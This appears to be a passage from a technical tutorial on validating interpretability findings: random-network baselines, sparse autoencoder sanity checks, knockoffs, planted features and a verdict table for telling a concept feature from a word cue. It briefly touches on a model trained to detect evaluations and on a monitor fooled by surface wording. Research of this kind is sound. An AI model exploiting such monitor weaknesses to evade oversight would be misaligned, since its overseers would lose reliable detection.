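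Comparing texts within a group brings back the need for discordant examples. In the thousand texts, TC-LEACE would have to estimate the cue's direction from ten reasoning texts without "wait" and ten other texts with it. The biographies that Marks and colleagues used for training contain no discordant examples, and ordinary LEACE would erase profession completely along with gender. An investigator with enough discordant texts to erase the cue cleanly could usually train the detector on them instead. Erasure makes more sense when other people will train their own detectors on the same activations, as when a hospital shares processed X-rays but wants to keep past treatment private.

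## Checking the tests themselves and reaching a verdict

A test can pass a feature that doesn't represent the concept or fail one that does. An investigator measures false passes by running the test where no such feature can exist, and misses by running it where the right answer is already known.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to predict emotional content, because it didn't correct for the number of spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks, which is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If T is the score on the real network and B is the number of random copies, then

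p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

Twenty copies are enough to reach p = 0.048.

The paper applied this to probes on the language model BERT. Probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the model at any layer. Probes for grammatical categories did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers still carry information about grammar, but much of it is already in the tokens, and random layers pass it on.

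This makes a random copy a good way to tell a concept from its cue. The copy receives the word "wait" as the trained network does, but it has never learned to reason. If a reasoning probe works as well on the random copy as on the trained network, the wording alone is enough for it to succeed. Likewise, if a factorial design shows a concept effect in a random copy, the effect must come from a cue that the design failed to balance. Running Devbunova's four kinds of text through a random copy of Llama would show how much of the 96-point context effect could come from differences in vocabulary between the sources.

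The result of a comparison with a random network depends on which weights are random. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The random copies of the model kept its trained token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the network. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random later layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better, so they had added something to the embeddings. If the embeddings had been random too, the comparison couldn't have separated what the layers learned from what the embeddings already contained.

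### Plausible labels for random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 units from each SAE and used the labels to predict where the units would fire. The prediction scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. The scores fell to around chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time it occurred.

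One unit in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the word "trainers", including in an advertisement for running shoes. Its label begins "Nouns denoting people who train others". The model had learned nothing about people or training, so the label attributes a concept to a unit that responds only to the word.

The entropy of a unit's activation across tokens did separate the trained models from the random ones. If pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t, the entropy is −Σ pₜ log pₜ. It is zero if the unit fires on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models and tended to stay lower in random ones. High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because units in the noise condition also had it and their labels had no predictive value. Only the trained models had units that fired on many different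 tokens and still had accurate labels.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Besides the label scores, it measured how well a single unit could classify texts and how well units could edit facts about cities in RAVEL. These are the results for one type of SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Classification with one unit | RAVEL |
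|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near random starting points | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper summarises the comparison as 0.69 against 0.72 and 0.73 against 0.72, but it uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on both. The "near random" directions can also move further from their starting points than the name suggests. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any target, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in this space. Even so, tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the RAVEL score only to 0.68, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

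The classification result has a simpler explanation. The test uses whichever of the SAE's 73,728 units best separates the classes, and among that many random directions, some will do well by chance.

### Choosing features on one half of the data

Suppose that none of an SAE's 16,384 features has anything to do with reasoning. If an investigator tests each one for a difference between reasoning and other text, about 164 will still have p below 0.01. The best of them can look impressive when the dataset is small. For independent features with normally distributed values, the largest Cohen's d to expect by chance is about

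- 1.4 with 20 texts in each group
- 0.18 with 1,000 texts in each group.

The remedy is to rank the features on one half of the texts and measure the chosen ones on the other half. The layer, threshold and prompt wording also have to be chosen on the first half. Copies, paraphrases and excerpts of the same document should go into the same half; otherwise the halves aren't independent. If 100 candidates are tested on the second half, requiring p below 0.0005 for each keeps the chance of even one false pass under 5%.

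Splitting the data protects against chance differences, but not against features that respond to a simpler cue. A feature that detects the word "wait" will separate reasoning from other text just as well in the second half of the data as in the first. The differences that Ma and colleagues found are far too large to be chance, so their candidate features do respond to something in the reasoning texts, but what they respond to is still an open question.

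### Knockoffs

With many candidates, an investigator may accept a few false ones as long as they make up a small share of the list. The false discovery rate is the expected size of that share. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls it with knockoffs, which are artificial rivals for the features:

1. For each feature, generate a knockoff that has the same correlations with the other features but ignores the labels.
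2. Fit one regression that predicts the label from all the features and all the knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
3. For each feature, compute W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.
4. Keep the features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

A feature that adds no information beyond the others is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features scoring well below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many of those scoring well above did so by chance, and q limits the share that did.

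Enkhbayar tested this on film reviews labelled positive or negative, using the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE units in Pythia 70M. With q = 0.1, the method kept 129 units at a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 units can have scored below their knockoffs by that margin. The formula also implies that at this q the method returns either no features or at least ten, so it is useful for shortening a list but can't confirm an individual feature.

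Whether a cue detector stays in the regression depends on which other features are included. In the first section's thousand texts, a detector of "wait" adds nothing to a perfect reasoning detector and would probably drop out. If the reasoning detector makes occasional mistakes, both can stay in. If the SAE has no reasoning detector, the "wait" detector easily stays in, which is correct because it helps to predict the label.

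The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to match the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but one of the selected units is zero on 95% of sentences, so the 10% rate is approximate. The procedure also limits only false discoveries, not misses, so it does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the units carry no relevant signal. An informative unit can go unselected because another unit carries the same information.

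### Planting the right answer

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also built artificial activations from known features, by drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 at a time, some far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation. One type recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. If a rare concept has no unit of its own, no test of individual units can find it. The directions occurred independently of each other, so the experiment doesn't address correlated cues. To do that, an investigator could plant a concept and a cue that agree 98% of the time and run the whole procedure on them.

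In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained tiny transformers on artificial languages whose structure they designed, including one for arithmetic in which each operator comes before its operands. One SAE unit fired when exactly one more expression was needed to finish the sequence. The researchers fixed this unit at its highest value, at zero and at a large negative value. The model still wrote the correct number of expressions every time in their four examples, which needed one, two, four and eight more. Fixing a unit for adjectives in a simple version of English had no visible effect on the output either.

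Menon and colleagues conclude that these units correlate with the planted properties but do not control the output. An investigator can use the grammar to infer what a successful network probably tracks, but not where in the network it is tracked. The grammar is therefore a better check on input tests than on interventions.

To check an intervention method, it helps to test it on a network whose algorithm is known because the weights were written by hand or compiled from a program. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. The input X is 0 or 1, the units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to zero never changes the output, because the other still carries the input, so an investigator who ablated them one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. But if the input is 0 and A is given the value it would have had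 with an input of 1, the output changes to 1, so this swap shows that the network does use A. Menon and colleagues tried high values as well as zero, so a backup of exactly this kind can't explain their result, though a network that averages several copies could behave as theirs did.

Another option is to take a trained network and a task whose variables are known. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the task in which GPT-2 Small has to work out that John gave the milk to Mary. Each prompt has three variables: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. For each value of a variable, such as "the other name is Mary", they computed

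feature = average activation on prompts with that value − average activation on all prompts.

To change Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted the Mary feature and added the Anna feature. They compared this with directly replacing the activations with those from a prompt about Anna. The two edits gave the same next word more than 80% of the time. The repeated name is a less informative test, because the model often gives that word without any edit. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the other name, but only by changing more features. SAEs with random decoder directions did much worse, so this editing test distinguishes learned directions from random ones.

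The experiment also showed how an SAE can miss something the network uses. At one point in the network, both names affect the answer by a similar amount. Over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned units for many values of the other name but few for the repeated one, whose features were slightly smaller. When Makelov and colleagues partly removed the larger features from the activations, new SAEs found more of the smaller ones. An SAE might miss a concept in the same way if the network represents it a little less strongly than its cue.

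All these cases are much simpler than reasoning in a large model. The names in Makelov and colleagues' prompts vary independently, the sentences follow templates, and each variable has a short list of possible values. A method that fails on such cases is unlikely to work on harder ones, but success is only modest evidence that it will work elsewhere. Training a known behaviour into a large model, as Donnelly and colleagues did with the § symbol for evaluations, is more realistic. However, this training determines what the model should detect, not which feature detects it.

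### What a miss rate does to a negative result

The search by Ma and colleagues passed none of 248 features. Let g be the share of genuine reasoning features among features of this kind, and let s be the chance that the test passes a genuine one. If the features are independent and the test never passes a false one, the chance of no passes is

(1 − sg)²⁴⁸.

This falls below 5% when sg exceeds 1.2%, so the 95% upper limit on g is 1.2% divided by s:

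| Chance that a genuine feature passes | Upper limit on the share of genuine features |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% |
| 79% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 21% | 5.7% |
| 1% | none |

The 79% row gives the pass rate for genuine detectors that err on 5% of the search's texts, and the 21% row gives the rate for those that err on 10%. Both rates apply if the search rejects every feature with enough counterexamples.

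The 248 features also aren't fully independent, because they come from neighbouring layers of a few models and the candidate lists for the two reasoning datasets overlap. If they carry only as much information as 62 independent features, the limit rises to 4.7% even with a perfect test. The limit applies to candidates that didn't respond to injected words, not to all the features in the SAE.

An investigator can estimate s by running exactly the same test on features whose meaning is known. If 18 of 20 pass, s is at least 72% with 95% confidence, and the limit on g becomes 1.7%. The chance that both limits hold is at least 90%. The known features should represent concepts about as difficult as the one in question, since every feature for French text might pass a test that most features for reasoning would fail.

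When a feature does pass, the false passes matter more. If f is the chance that a feature that isn't genuine passes, then

chance that a passing feature is genuine = gs / (gs + (1 − g)f).

If 1% of the candidate features represent the concept (g), 80% of those pass the tests (s), and 2% of the other features also pass (f), then only 29% of the features that pass represent the concept. Reducing f to 0.1% raises this to 89%. Testing random networks and random features gives an estimate of f, but the estimate is probably too low, because they have fewer ways to imitate a concept than a trained network does.

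### From results to a verdict

The table below combines the tests. The "Paraphrase" column shows how the feature responds when a text with both the concept and the cue is rewritten to remove the cue. "Ablation" shows how removing the feature affects an output that depends on the concept, compared with a control edit of the same size. "Swap" shows which kind of source changes that output. A concept source differs from the base text only in the concept, and a cue source differs only in the cue.

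| Cue alone | Concept alone | Paraphrase | Ablation | Swap | Wording that the results justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | fires | fires | changes the output | concept source | Represents the concept and not the cue tested, and the model uses it on inputs like these |
| silent | fires | fires | no change | concept source | Represents the concept and can change the output, but the model can do without it here |
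| silent | fires | fires | no change | neither | Detects the concept, with no evidence yet that the model uses it |
| fires | silent | silent | either | cue source or neither | Detects the cue, with any effect on the output reported separately |
| fires | fires | fires | either | any | Responds to both, as a mixture or as a broader property |
| silent | silent | silent | either | any | Responds only to the concept and the cue together |
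| silent | fires | silent | either | any | Undecided, because the paraphrase may have removed another cue or the concept itself |
| varies by setting | varies by setting | varies by setting | either | any | Depends on context, with a separate verdict for each setting |

The wording should also name the model, the cue and the kinds of text. If random copies of the network give the same pattern, the results don't justify a verdict about the concept.

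Here is an invented case. An investigator picks a candidate reasoning feature on one half of the data, then measures it on 200 new texts, 50 in each cell. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are:

| | "Wait" present | "Wait" absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning present | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning absent | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The concept effect is 1.2 and the cue effect is 2.6, each with a standard error of 0.14. The interaction of 0.4 could easily be chance, since its standard error is 0.28. In 20 random copies of the model, the best feature chosen by the same procedure never has a concept effect above 0.3, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the 1.2.

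Paraphrasing lowers the average from 4.0 to 1.3, and putting "wait" back restores it to 3.9. The paraphrases therefore kept the reasoning, and the loss of the word caused the drop. Ablating the feature lowers the probability of the correct next step by one percentage point, the same as the control edit. Ablating the feature also lowers the probability of a comma after "wait" from 70% to 40%. Swaps from both kinds of source make a comma more likely, with a larger increase from the cue source, but neither changes the next step of the argument.

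These results match the row for a feature that responds to both the concept and the cue. To test whether the feature responds to hesitation more broadly, the investigator writes stories in which someone hesitates at a door, without reasoning or the word "wait". The feature averages 0.3 on these stories, about the same as on texts with neither property, so hesitation is unlikely to be the explanation. The concept effect is similar in mathematics (1.1) and chat messages (1.3), so the mixed result doesn't come from averaging two settings in which the feature behaves differently.

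The investigator can then report that, in this model and these two kinds of text, the feature responds to both the word "wait" and reasoning, but about twice as strongly to the word. Changing the feature affects punctuation but no measured part of the reasoning. The feature would have an AUROC of 0.99 for reasoning on the first section's thousand texts, but about 0.16 on the 20 discordant texts among them. On those 20, a monitor that used the feature to detect reasoning would usually rank a message that says "wait" without reasoning above an argument without the word.
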